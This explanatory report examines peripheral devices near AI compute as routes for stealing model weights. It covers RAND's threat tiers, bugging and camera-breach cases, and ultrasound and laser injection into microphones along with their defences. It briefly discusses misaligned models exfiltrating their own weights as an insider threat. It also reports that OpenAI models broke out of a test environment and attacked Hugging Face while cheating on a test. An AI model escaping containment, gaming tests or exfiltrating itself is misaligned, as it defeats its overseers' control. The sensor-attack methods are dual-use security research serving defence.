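# Peripheral devices in and near AI compute as an escape route for model weights

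## Model weights and the devices around them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, adjusted during training on a very large body of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret and store them mostly in data centres. Much of AI security is about preventing their exfiltration, which means the unauthorised removal of data from a protected system.

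The machines that hold model weights have many peripheral devices in and around them. A peripheral device is any device in or near a computing system other than its main processors, memory and storage. Examples include a temperature sensor, a security camera, a microphone in a nearby office, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server board that monitors and controls the server even when the main system is off. Peripherals also include the building's operational technology (OT), which runs power, cooling and other physical plant. Researchers have shown that some sensors respond to signals they were not designed to receive, and spies have long listened through ordinary objects. It is much less clear whether these techniques would help someone get an AI model's weights out of a building.

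### Why a copy is worth stealing

RAND, a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's weights contain the results of nearly everything its developer spends on it. To reproduce the weights without stealing them, a rival needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both early models by now. A thief avoids those costs and, besides the weights, needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture, which is the model's structure before training, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.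 The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. An insight gives a thief nothing to run immediately, but it can improve every model they later train if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block, while some insights fit into a few sentences of conversation.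 A slow route out of a building could therefore leak such insights long before it could leak a full set of weights.

### Where the weights exist unencrypted

Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit between machines, but the weights must be decrypted when the model runs because the chips compute on the actual numbers. Those chips are mostly accelerators, processors specialised for AI calculations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes a design in which data arrive at the accelerator encrypted, only the accelerator decrypts them, and it encrypts everything again before the rest of the server can reach it. The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory during computation, so the draft calls for tamper protection around that memory.

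Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that shields data while a program is using it. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step for weight security, though RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. Gaps remained two years later. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in the server's main processor instead of on the accelerator itself, and that the threat models of commercial products leave out physical attacks. The omission of physical attacks matters most for devices close to the hardware.

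Weights are also found outside the accelerators. RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. Each setting can create further copies, and one poorly guarded copy undoes the protection of all the others. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Unlike a server in a locked hall, a laptop in an office is near phones, meeting-room equipment and perhaps a window. How much peripheral devices matter therefore depends partly on how far developers have confined weights to data centres.

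### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

An outsider starts with no access and has to find a way in as well as a way out. Outsiders range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states, and RAND sorts them by operational capacity (OC). OC1 is roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and RAND puts insiders in the same class. OC4 is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state. OC5 is a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The Security Levels (SL) follow the same scale. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, one at SL2 most OC2 operations, one at SL3 OC3 operations, and one at SL4 most OC4 operations.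 RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations.

RAND thought SL5 was unattainable in 2024. Its experts also disagreed so much about the top of the scale that anyone using it should be careful. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

An employee or contractor usually has far less money and technical skill than a criminal syndicate, but has a badge, a login and a reason to be in the room. RAND groups insiders with syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A state can also gain inside access by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by placing its own candidate in a job. Most of RAND's experts regarded insiders as a significant risk, but they disagreed on the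 remedy. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insider threats and weight exfiltration among the dangers of models that a developer runs only for its own staff. It adds that such a model is likely no easier to steal than one the developer also offers to the public, and may be harder.

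Thiergart and colleagues describe AI models that might sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat". RAND's five capacities do not fit such a model well, because they are measured in people, months and dollars. A model cannot carry a disk out of the building, but it already runs on machines that hold its weights, may write and execute code there, and can work continuously. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The models were trying to cheat on a test, so the episode is evidence about how well developers contain their models, and only indirectly about weight theft.

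Thiergart and colleagues hold that defences against a hostile state and against a misaligned model substantially overlap, and the first version of their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at the model. That seems reasonable for walls and network limits, which work regardless of who or what is trying to get the weights out, but less clearly so for peripheral devices. Guards and searches can keep a stranger's microphone out of a room, but they don't protect against a sensor that the operator installed and that software inside the system can already read.

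### Air gaps and side channels

An old defense against theft over a network is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of high-risk systems, told Booth that nuclear plants often isolate equipment this way. AI companies commonly rely on sandboxes, which separate a program from its surroundings by software alone, and Khlaaf called these "notoriously insecure".

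An air gap is awkward for a product that customers reach over the internet, as RAND acknowledged. It suits a model that a developer uses internally. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider this second case, in which a laboratory close to automating its own AI research keeps development, training and internal use on an isolated network.

But an air gap cuts only network connections. Staff still come and go, and operators still need a way to bring in software and data. The equipment also still gives off heat, sound and radio waves. Security researchers call unintended physical traces of computation like these, or like power use, side channels when they reveal information. The US government has studied such leaks for decades under the name TEMPEST, which covers both the emissions and their control. RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks and side-channel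 attacks. Its experts disagreed much more about the feasibility of side-channel attacks than about that of ordinary hacking. RAND noted that academics seldom study some of the vectors outside ordinary hacking, and that only a few actors use them.

### How a sensor turns the world into numbers

A sensor converts something physical, such as sound, light or temperature, into measurements a computer can use. Most modern sensors have four main parts, according to *SoK*, a systematic review of sensor weaknesses (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

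The transducer interacts with the physical world. In a microphone, sound waves move a small, sensitive element, and the transducer turns this movement into an electrical signal. That signal is weak and noisy, so the signal conditioning circuits amplify it, filter out unwanted parts, and convert it to digital form. The communication interface then passes the data to the computer. A power supply provides a steady voltage to the other three parts, and any of the four can introduce a weakness.

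Xiao and colleagues write a device's intended behaviour as a function, y = f(x), where x is the physical input and y the output. For a microphone, x is audible sound, between about 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, and y is a recording of it.

Components also respond to inputs outside their specification. A microphone can react to ultrasound, which is sound above 20 kilohertz and too high for people to hear, and to laser light of varying brightness. An attacker can shape either signal so that the microphone outputs something like a spoken command while the room is silent. The computer receives this output as a stream of numbers and may well treat it as a voice. Xiao and colleagues call this an out-of-band vulnerability, a weakness that arises because a sensor responds to signals outside its intended range (the ultrasound) or of the wrong physical kind (the laser).

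### Injection, leakage and takeover

Signal injection means making a sensor report something false by sending it a physical signal it was not designed to accept. The ultrasound and the laser are examples. The signal travels from the attacker to the sensor. It can make the measurement false or, if strong enough, drown out the real signal and make the measurement unavailable.

Signal injection by itself carries no data out, and the attacker normally cannot see the false reading it produces. In most of the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, attackers have no physical access to the sensor and judge success from indirect signs, such as a change in an indicator light or in the system's behaviour. For an injected signal to contribute to a theft, some system would have to act on the false reading, and data would then have to leave by a separate route with its own capacity and defences. A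 demonstration that a laser can cause false readings in a microphone is therefore not enough to show that anyone could remove a file.

Leakage is the reverse of injection. A device gives off a physical signal that reveals something about what is happening inside it, which makes it a side channel. The wires in a sensor, for instance, can act as small antennas and radiate traces of the signals they carry. Researchers have worked out what people typed on a touchscreen from its electromagnetic emissions. Injection and leakage can share a cause, because a wire that unintentionally transmits may also receive. Unlike injection, though, leakage takes information out, and the practical questions are how much information the trace contains, how fast it comes and how far away someone can pick it up.

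An attacker can take over a device by running unauthorised code on it, which RAND describes as making the device execute commands "dictated by an attacker rather than by its legitimate owner". An attacker who takes over a camera or management controller this way can use whatever the device already has, including its lens, microphone and network connection. A hijacked microphone that records a meeting is still responding to sound as its designers intended. Xiao and colleagues exclude both software attacks and eavesdropping through a sensor's normal function from their review because neither depends on a flaw in how the sensor responds to the physical world.

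The categories overlap in some experiments. Xiao and colleagues mention scenarios in which the attacker also plants malware on the victim's device to read the sensor's output. In those cases the malware provides access to the data, and a physical filter on the sensor would not remove that access.

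## Cameras, room controllers and hidden recorders: cases from 1945 to 2026

People have spied through devices they smuggled into a room and through devices that were already there. In Moscow, in Dili and allegedly at OpenAI, somebody planted a listening device. In March 2021 intruders broke into security cameras that the company Verkada had sold to customers. The fifth case, from 2018, is a set of flaws in meeting-room controllers, which researchers disclosed as a risk and which, unlike the other four cases, is not an incident.

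### Listening devices in Moscow and Dili

In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden plaque of the Great Seal of the United States. The plaque concealed a listening device, later known as "The Thing", which had no power source and worked only while someone outside directed radio waves at it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it picked up conversations in the room for years until US intelligence discovered it in 1952. A device like this has no battery to run down, and a search team can't detect it by its transmissions when nobody is directing radio waves at it.

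The Americans hung the plaque themselves, so Soviet agents did not need to get into the room. The plaque responded to radio waves by design, not through an out-of-band vulnerability. The rule that mattered was the embassy's practice on gifts. US rules now restrict cameras and microphones in rooms that hold highly classified information, but such a ban works best on things people recognise as electronic, and the plaque looked like a wall decoration.

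In 2004 agents of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating over oil at the time, and the resulting agreements on their sea boundary were worth billions of dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the advantage Australia gained unfair. A former Australian intelligence officer, known only as Witness K, made the operation public.

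East Timor later took Australia to international arbitration over the treaty, so some law did apply, but only years after the talks. Preventing the bugging would have taken a domestic rule on who may work in a cabinet room, who watches them, and who inspects the room when they leave. A data centre operator faces much the same questions about every contractor who services the cooling or replaces a camera.

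### Flaws in room controllers

In 2018, security researchers disclosed vulnerabilities in Crestron's building control systems and touch panels, which were then common in hotels and conference rooms. An attacker could have used the devices to monitor a room covertly without smuggling anything into it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as a risk but name no victim. There was no known breach to which data breach laws could apply. Each building's operator set the relevant rules on how quickly to update such equipment and whether to allow it in sensitive rooms. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because people are unlikely to notice that a touch panel is being used to eavesdrop on them.

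In 2017 researchers disclosed eight vulnerabilities in Bluetooth, the short-range radio link used by headphones and similar accessories. An attacker could use them to take over a device without pairing with it or needing its owner to do anything. The vulnerabilities affected 5.3 billion devices, a figure that counts every device open to attack, whether or not anyone used it to eavesdrop. In late 2025 other researchers reported a weakness in a Google protocol that runs on top of Bluetooth. It let strangers pair with audio devices without permission, which made eavesdropping possible.

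### The Verkada cameras

In March 2021 a group of outsiders broke into Verkada, which runs an online service that customers use to manage their security cameras. The attack had real victims, and a break-in at the supplier could expose many customers at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the group reached live feeds, video archives and, in some cases, internal networks. The intruders then publicised the breach themselves by showing footage to journalists.

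Verkada reported that the intruders had accessed video and images from fewer than 100 of its customers. Press reports put the number of cameras within the intruders' reach at about 150,000, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write of hundreds of thousands. Most of the gap is between what the intruders could have watched and what Verkada found they had accessed. For a customer deciding whether to trust such a camera, the number within reach is probably more useful, since the intruders chose which feeds to open.

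In 2024, three years after the Verkada breach, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company under consumer protection law of failing to secure its customers' video. Verkada settled and agreed to run a security programme that outside assessors would check. It also paid $2.95 million over a separate allegation about marketing emails. The case did not address whether customers should put internet-managed cameras in sensitive rooms.

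Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the breach twice, once as an example of surveillance and once as an example of how attackers get past physical security. An intruder who controls a building's cameras can watch the staff and may be able to hide a break-in from the guards. If the cameras also give access to an internal network, the intruder can use them as a starting point for ordinary hacking.

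### The recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room that executives used, on about 30 September 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into one of the television's USB ports, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him.

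The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. Participants often discussed unpublished research, product plans, the company's technical progress and its dealings with governments. With a badge, an employee can evidently get close to conversations they have no permission to hear.

The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. ABC News reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that cameras elsewhere in the offices had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere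 in the building.

So cameras supplied much of the evidence. Keeping them away from anything sensitive, the simplest lesson of the Verkada breach, would therefore have a drawback. A camera in the conference room might have shown who planted the recorder, but it would also have been one more device an intruder could use to watch the meetings.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company said this early in the investigation and has an interest in reassuring people. Its statement does not cover what people said in the room. ABC News noted that the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings.

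Alfozan faces a single charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. He has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage, although prosecutors said in October that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

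On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

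It is therefore still unclear who planted the recorder and whether anyone else was involved. It is better established that somebody put it in a room where OpenAI's executives met, and that it stayed there for about two days. The federal law against interception and OpenAI's own limits on who could use the room were already in force, but they did not keep the recorder out.

### Surveillance through other devices

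Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder. They list 44 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to obtain insights, in nine categories. One vector, "surveillance via access to other devices", covers any watching or listening an attacker can do after gaining access to a device near sensitive work, whether it belongs to the developer, an employee, a supplier or the building. The attacker can observe people as they work without stealing a file.

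Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give four groups of such devices:

- employees' own equipment, such as laptops, phones, headsets and wearables
- meeting-room equipment, such as conferencing systems, speakerphones and smart displays
- building systems and shared devices, such as security cameras, badge kiosks, room-control panels, printers and smart televisions
- monitors and the equipment that feeds them

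The last group is easy to overlook. Even if a developer secures a computer well, an attacker who has taken over its monitor can read what is on the screen without compromising the computer.

The Crestron flaws and the Verkada breach are the study's two examples of this vector. The Moscow plaque and the East Timor devices fall under a separate vector, "internal surveillance", in which the attacker gets into a building, or gets an object into it, for long enough to place or switch on their own device. The recorder at OpenAI belongs there too, because the listening device was the recorder, not the television it was plugged into. The official account does not describe anyone hacking the television.

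An operator can find a planted recorder by searching the room, but securing its own conferencing system means keeping the device updated, cutting it off from other networks, or doing without its microphone. None of these cases involved a misaligned model, which would have to rely on devices already installed.

### What conversations and screens give away

None of the five cases was a theft of model weights. The planted devices could pick up speech, the Verkada intruders got pictures and some network access, and the Crestron flaws could have allowed covert monitoring of rooms. A conversation or a screen can reveal an insight but not a full set of weights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank visual and audio surveillance as a high priority for protecting insights. For weights, they consider many such methods relevant "only as an instrumental step" in a much more complicated operation. For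 example, a recorded meeting might reveal who has access to a system, but the thief would still have to get in and bring the data out.

Screens can reveal as much as conversations, and people may be able to read them without any device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which white-hat hackers, who test security with permission, tried to get sensitive information by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. Distance does not always prevent this. In 1980 US drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers inside an apartment across the street.

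Removing a camera's microphone does not always prevent it from capturing speech. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from silent video of everyday objects, including a bag of chips and a plant, by measuring how sound made them vibrate. They used high-speed video, which ordinary security cameras do not normally record, so the result is a weak reason to worry about a typical corridor camera.

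A spy may not need equipment. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were most concerned about human intelligence, information gathered from and through people. Employees reveal information in casual conversation and conference talks. A hidden recorder is therefore one of the more laborious ways to learn what a company's researchers know, and a developer that searched its meeting rooms every week would still face most of the problem.

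These five cases cannot show how common such cases are. A search, a whistleblower, a researcher or the intruders themselves revealed them, and the bug in the Moscow plaque went undetected for about seven years. Similar successful operations may well have stayed secret, including some against AI companies.

The Verkada breach comes closest to a route for weights because, in some cases, the intruders gained access to customers' internal networks, which can carry any kind of file, not just video. Whether someone could steal weights that way depends on what else is on the camera's network and how much data can leave it.

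## Ultrasound that microphones record as speech

The recorder at OpenAI used a microphone to pick up what people said. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that a microphone can also record speech that nobody has spoken. The researchers, at Zhejiang University in China, directed ultrasound at phones, a smart speaker and other devices that run voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. People nearby could not hear the sound, but the assistants treated it as a spoken command. Much of the later research on microphones builds on this experiment.

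### The squared term

An ideal microphone would be linear, meaning that its output would rise and fall in exact proportion to the sound reaching it. Real microphones come close to this for audible sound but not for ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference with one extra term:

output = A × s + B × s²

Here s is the incoming sound, and A and B are constants that depend on the hardware. The first term is a faithful copy of the sound. The second is distortion, which hardly matters in normal use because B is small.

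Squaring a sound creates frequencies that were not in it. If the sound consists of two tones, the squared term contains new tones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. Two tones can be too high to hear but close enough together that their difference is audible. With a richer mixture of ultrasound, these differences can add up to something very like a spoken sentence, which forms only inside the microphone and its amplifier.

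Manufacturers fit a filter that removes ultrasound, but it comes after the amplifier. By then the false speech is at ordinary speech frequencies, so it passes through the filter as a real voice would.

Xiao and colleagues rate the attack as needing no knowledge of the particular sensor, since all microphones are slightly non-linear. This slightly understates what an attacker needs to know, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the ultrasound separately for each model, and some models responded only within a very narrow range of settings.

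### What counted as success in 2017

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems. The devices included phones, tablets, laptops, a smart speaker, a watch and a car. In the activation test, they tried to wake the assistant with its wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", without touching the device. In the recognition test, they switched the assistant on by hand and then tried to get a command through. They counted an attempt as successful only if the assistant's transcript matched the intended words exactly. A real attacker wouldn't need an exact match, because an assistant may act on a command after recognizing only the key words.

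Every device that had a wake phrase responded to it, and the commands got through on every model except the iPhone 6 Plus. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres away and an Amazon Echo from 165, but an iPhone 5s only from 7.5 and the car from 10. The iPhone 6 Plus woke only when the source was 2 centimetres away. Phones running the same assistant could differ widely, but two phones of the same model gave similar results, so the hardware seems to matter more than the speech software.

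The test conditions were favourable. The devices sat on a table facing the source in a fairly quiet laboratory, and on devices with several microphones the researchers tested the most susceptible one. With background noise at the level of an office, an Apple Watch recognised both the wake phrase and a short command every time. With noise at the level of a street, it recognised the wake phrase in 90 per cent of attempts but the command in only 30 per cent. Longer commands fail more often because the device has to recognise more words correctly.

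The commands were ordinary requests, such as opening a website, switching on airplane mode or starting navigation in a car. The one most relevant to a developer's offices was placing a video call, which turns the phone into a listening device and sends the sound out of the room over the phone's own connection. An eavesdropper could learn about as much this way as from a hidden recorder.

### From two metres to twenty

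Another group reported similar results the same month in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017). Its attack succeeded every time against an Android phone at 3 metres and in 80 per cent of attempts against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. According to a second paper called *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018), the sound was partly audible at those distances.

Roy and colleagues explain why it is hard to make the attack both long-range and silent. Because B is small, the ultrasound has to be strong when it reaches the microphone, or the false speech is lost in the noise. But loudspeakers are non-linear too, so when an attacker turns one up, it starts to produce the same false speech itself, and people nearby hear the command. Roy and colleagues got round this with a larger installation and reached about 7.6 metres. Their attack worked across a large room, or from outside a house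 with its windows open, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

The Zhejiang group's follow-up, *The Feasibility of Injecting Inaudible Voice Commands to Voice Assistants* (2019), holds the range record of 19.8 metres. Xiao and colleagues' review for a February 2026 conference still gave about 20 metres as the longest published range. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) points out that the record needed bulky equipment. Studies that kept the power low to stay silent remained within about 3 metres. So far an attacker has had to choose between long range and equipment that is easy to carry or hide, although researchers are working to reduce this trade-off.

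*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the air for most of the route by sending ultrasound through a tabletop to a phone lying on it, which gets past obstacles that would block sound in the air. Across six phones, the median rate of waking the voice assistant was above 89.8 per cent. But the attacker has to hide a device under the table beforehand and needs a sample of the owner's voice. Anyone who can hide a device in a developer's meeting room could also leave a recorder there, which is simpler and picks up everything said in the room.

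Among the newest studies, *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) targets large language models that take spoken input rather than voice assistants. It describes the earlier ultrasound methods as too sensitive to the device and its surroundings to deliver long, structured instructions reliably. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines microphones deliberately altered during manufacture. The hidden commands got through an altered microphone in all 50 trials, while unaltered ones produced only noise under the same conditions. An operator who buys equipment with microphones therefore relies on the supply chain as well as the published design.

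### What the attack needs in order to matter

A microphone has to be present and switched on, which rules out most servers but not the phones, laptops and conferencing equipment that people use near them.

Some software then has to act on what the microphone picks up. In the published attacks, this was nearly always a consumer voice assistant that had its owner's permission to make calls or open websites. None of these researchers attacked a server or tried to remove a file from one. If a microphone only feeds a recording or a conference call, the false speech would just add a strange sentence to it. The danger grows with what the software is allowed to do, so the shift towards spoken control of language models matters. If a developer let staff give voice instructions to an AI agent that could reach weights or the systems around them, a false command could do far more than start a video call.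 Keeping voice control away from such systems removes that risk, regardless of the microphone's quality.

Walls and closed windows blocked the sound in experiments by Roy and colleagues, who left open whether much stronger equipment could get through. A data centre hall with solid walls should therefore be hard to attack from the street. The Apple Watch results suggest that the hall's noise would hinder the attack further, though none of these studies tested it in such a place. A source already inside the building avoids the walls, and Xiao and colleagues mention studies in which a device's loudspeaker played the malicious sound to its own microphone.

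As with any signal injection, data would still have to leave by another route, and an operator can monitor or block that route without knowing anything about ultrasound.

### Filters and covers

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017, citing the iPhone 6 Plus as evidence that a mass-produced phone could resist the attack. Xiao and colleagues rate it as cheap, with little effect on the sensor's normal performance. However, it has to be built in at the design stage, so it does not protect devices people already own.

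Manufacturers do not seem to have adopted it widely. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) list five recent phones, including the iPhone 16 Pro and Google's Pixel 8 Pro, and four smart speakers as targets for all three ultrasound attacks they reproduced. They built a small plastic microphone cover whose shape absorbs ultrasound, so it needs no power or software. The cover stopped every attack at the longest distances from the earlier studies and more than 93 per cent at half a metre. The devices still recognised their owners' speech normally.

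Each of those rates comes from 30 attempts in a controlled setting, so even a perfect score does not rule out occasional failures. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the cover is bulky and works only on a fixed range of frequencies, which an attacker might learn to avoid. It is opaque, so it blocks laser light, but it does not stop electromagnetic interference, which can reach the microphone's wiring without passing through the air as sound.

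### Detecting the distortion

The squared term can also reveal the attack, because it acts on the hidden command as well as on the ultrasound carrying it. This leaves a faint trace of the voice at very low frequencies, where real speech has almost no energy. Roy and colleagues wrote software to detect the trace. It caught 98 per cent of the attacks they tried, and 97 per cent of the recordings it flagged were real attacks. An attacker who tries to mask the trace with noise either damages the command or makes the recording suspicious in another way.

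This is much better evidence than there was for the first detector. Zhang and colleagues had also trained software to tell false speech from real speech, and it made no mistakes, but they tested it on only 14 recordings of a single phrase.

Detection is harder across many kinds of device. When Ning and colleagues tried the distortion method on recent phones, the microphones differed so much that attacks on three models, including the iPhone 14 Pro, passed as genuine speech. They were arguing for their own cover, so they had a reason to look for such failures, but any operator with a mix of phones and laptops would face the same problem. Detection is also harder on smart speakers because many do not let outside software examine the raw sound.

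A device with several microphones can instead compare what they record. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) does this using the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, as *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) explains. The method can also tell which direction the attack is coming from, which would help a guard find the source. Roy and colleagues note that a manufacturer could also add a microphone that detects ultrasound.

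Liu and colleagues object that a detector may detect an attack only after the assistant has carried out the command, and that some systems respond by switching the microphone off, which stops the owner from using the assistant. They propose playing a constant inaudible masking sound through the phone's speaker, and report that it blocked more than 98 per cent of attacks. Keeping the assistant available is an advantage for consumers, but someone guarding a room near model weights would probably be happy to do without it.

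### Voice checks, buttons and removal

Many assistants try to respond only to their owner. This gave limited protection in 2017, because Siri checked the speaker's voice for the wake phrase but usually accepted the command after it from anyone, and the Amazon Echo accepted both from anyone. Xiao and colleagues report that a replayed command does not easily pass a modern voice check. But Roy and colleagues assumed in 2018 that an attacker could synthesise the owner's voice, and Liu and colleagues used cloned voices in the tabletop experiment. A voice check will stop a careless attacker but is poor protection against a state that can record an employee speaking.

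A physical button is harder to bypass. If the assistant listens only while someone presses the button, ultrasound alone cannot wake it, and an attacker would also need something else, such as malware on the device. *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) recommends such a button, along with making microphones less sensitive so that they pick up only nearby speech. The button does not help while the owner is using the assistant, a situation Zhang and colleagues recreated by switching the assistant on by hand.

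None of these researchers tested removing the microphone, but there is little to test, since the device needs one to turn ultrasound into speech. Consumers would lose the product they paid for, which is presumably why the research concentrates on other defences. In a server hall, few people need to talk to a machine, so removal would inconvenience almost no one. Finding every microphone is harder, because many are built into laptops, monitors and other equipment bought for other purposes.

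## Laser light that microphones record as sound

Light passes through closed windows, which blocked ultrasound in the experiments by Roy and colleagues. In November 2019, researchers in Japan and the United States announced that a laser beam of varying brightness, aimed at a microphone, could make a voice assistant act on a command that nobody had spoken. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) described the experiments in full. The devices in those experiments are now old, but later studies have reproduced the effect on newer ones and largely explained it.

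### How a microphone responds to light

Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems) microphones, which have tiny mechanical parts built on a chip. Sound enters through a hole in the casing and moves a diaphragm, a membrane roughly a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and a small circuit measures the movement. Light can enter through the same hole.

The attacker makes the beam brighter and dimmer in the pattern of a recorded voice. The diaphragm absorbs some of the light, so it warms and cools in that pattern, and so does the air next to it. As the air expands and contracts, it pushes the diaphragm much as a sound wave would. The diaphragm also bends slightly as it warms, because its materials expand by different amounts. Some light may reach the circuit too, where it generates a current directly. The microphone's output is roughly the sum of these effects:

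output ≈ G × (a + b) + H × c

Here a is the movement due to heated air, b is the movement due to bending, and c is the current that light generates in the circuit. G and H depend on the microphone's design.

Researchers took several years to work out how much each effect contributes. Sugawara and colleagues opened one microphone and got the strongest signal by shining a laser on its circuit. Covering the circuit with opaque resin stopped that signal, but shining the laser on the diaphragm still produced one. In *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* (2021), Cyr, Sugawara and Fu tested four microphone models and concluded that movement of the diaphragm was the main cause.

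Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025) report the fullest measurements in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*. They tested eight commercial microphones, starting with infrared light that heats silicon but cannot generate a current in it. They removed most of the air in a vacuum chamber to isolate the signal from the bending of the diaphragm. They then let the air back in to measure how much the heated air added, and used other colours of light to include the effect of current generated in the microphone's circuit.

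Under blue light, heated air produced the strongest signal in seven of the eight microphones. Under near-infrared light, which is just beyond visible red, the light's effect on the circuit produced the strongest signal in six of them, 2 to 100 times stronger than the signal from heat. Seven of the eight had resin covering the circuit, but the resin did not block enough of the infrared light. In two models, the infrared light generated so much current that the microphone stopped working until a few seconds after the light went off.

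*Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) had ruled out the circuit as a cause after comparing one microphone model with a light sensor. Cyr and colleagues measured a contribution from the circuit in that same model, so their account seems more reliable. The difference matters when designing a cover, because a material that blocks visible light may still let infrared through.

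### Tests on 17 devices

Sugawara and colleagues tested ten smart speakers, three phones, a tablet, a thermostat, a security camera and a television streaming box. Between them, the devices ran voice assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. The researchers tried four commands: asking the time, setting the volume to zero, ordering a laser pointer and opening a garage door. They counted an attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised all four commands three times in a row. This was a strict test of reliability, but the device did not have to carry out the commands, so it could pass even if it had no garage door to open.

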